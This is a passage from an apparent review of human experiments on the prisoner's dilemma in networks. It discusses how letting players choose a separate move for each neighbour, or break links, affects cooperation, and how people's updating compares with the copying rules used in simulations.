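In all the network experiments so far, players had to treat their neighbours alike. In *The Concomitance of Prosociality and Social Networking Agency*, Jia, Romić and colleagues (2023) had 735 people play the prisoner's dilemma on a lattice, and raised the share who could choose a separate move for each neighbour in steps from none to all. Cooperating cost 2 and gave the neighbour 6, which corresponds to T = 1.5 and S = −0.5.

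*Social networking agency and prosociality are inextricably linked in economic games* (2025) is a peer-reviewed study by a team that includes a Kobe University researcher. The university (2025) reports that cooperation was 14% when no player could choose separately, over 80% when every player could, and in between in populations with both kinds of player.

A player who can choose a separate move for each neighbour can retaliate against a defector without hurting anyone else. If three of four neighbours cooperate and one defects, cooperating with all four earns 3 × 4 − 2 = 10. Defecting only against the defector raises this to 12 and gives the other three no reason to retaliate. A player who must make the same move against every neighbour has to either keep helping the defector or stop helping everyone.

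Players who could choose separately already cooperated more in the first round, so part of the increase came before anyone could respond to a neighbour. After that, cooperation stayed roughly level or fell slightly, with no sign of the swings between majorities that Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues found in their model with separate strategies.

The evidence on switching is less direct. When nobody could choose a separate move for each neighbour, most players defected nearly all the time. When everyone could, most were conditional cooperators who typically played tit for tat, repeating the neighbour's last move. If two tit-for-tat players both start by cooperating, neither ever switches. If one starts by cooperating and the other by defecting, both switch every round, but the number of cooperative moves stays the same. Cooperation was over 80%, so on most links both players probably settled into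 cooperating every round.

Tit for tat also keeps a conflict on the link where it began, whereas in the model by Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues defection can spread from one of a player's links to the others. If people respond to each neighbour based only on that neighbour's behaviour, the network has little effect. *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure* points out that when players choose their move towards each neighbour independently, the network game becomes a set of separate two-person games.

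People sometimes respond to more than how a partner treated them. In the experiment in *Targeted Cooperative Actions Shape Social Networks*, participants decided in each round whom to start or stop helping. The rule that best described their choices was dislike of unequal payoffs, as they tended to help people who were worse off and stop helping those who were better off. In the copying models, by contrast, players imitate those who earn high payoffs.

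People can also treat neighbours differently by breaking links with some of them. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that cooperation stayed high when people could change their links often, because they broke links with defectors and formed new ones with cooperators. When they could change links only rarely, cooperation failed.

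### People compared with the copying rules

Under all the copying rules, a defector whose neighbours all defect has no cooperator to copy and must keep defecting. In Aragón, pupils in this position cooperated in the next round about a third of the time, and in the ring experiments players did so about a sixth of the time. In this respect people are more like the players in the simulations by Holme and colleagues, who sometimes flip at random, though much less often, at rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

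As long as people keep experimenting this much, the population has no absorbing state, so both behaviours would keep returning. But people may experiment less with experience, and in Aragón the number of pupils who almost never cooperated was still growing at the end.

The rules also assume that people imitate neighbours who earn more. In Aragón, the largest difference in earnings that pupils could see did not predict their next move. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues analysed the decisions of 400 players, some on fixed lattices and others with changing neighbours (*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, 2012). Both groups updated their strategies in much the same way, which did not promote cooperation.

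The evidence against copying is weaker where b/c is above k. In several experiments where cooperation failed, players could not see their neighbours' payoffs, so they could not have copied the highest earner. Players in the ring experiments could see payoffs, and the results matched a rule derived from payoff-based copying. But they matched in the level of cooperation in each group, which other ways of updating could also produce.

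Some models do not involve copying. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) obtains moody conditional cooperation from reinforcement learning, in which players repeat moves that have earned them high payoffs. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fits the Aragón results with players who weigh their own payoff against following a norm. Introspection is closer to reinforcement learning than the copying rules are. It does not fit the pupils' behavior well either, because defecting earned them at least as much as cooperating in every round, yet about 30% still cooperated at the end.

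### How far the experiments reach

In the network experiments, cooperation and defection coexisted at steady levels over tens of rounds. In Aragón, individual pupils switched moves far more often than the total number of cooperators changed. With about 37% of pupils switching each round, a typical pupil would have changed move 18 or 19 times in 51 rounds. Audience members in the two-hub network switch about eight times in the same number of rounds at T = 1.5.

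The experiments were too short to show whether any player is permanent in the sense used for simulations. At 20 seconds per round, matching the 15,000 rounds that Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues simulated would take 83 hours of continuous play. A pupil who defected in all 51 rounds might have cooperated in the next, and a slow system-wide shift could look like a steady trend over such a short time.

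Session length can also affect researchers' conclusions. The Yale students' cooperation showed no significant trend over 50 rounds, but the claim of stability in the online experiment is based on the last seven of 15 rounds. A decline of half a percentage point per round would be hard to detect over seven rounds, but over 50 it would lower cooperation by 25 percentage points.
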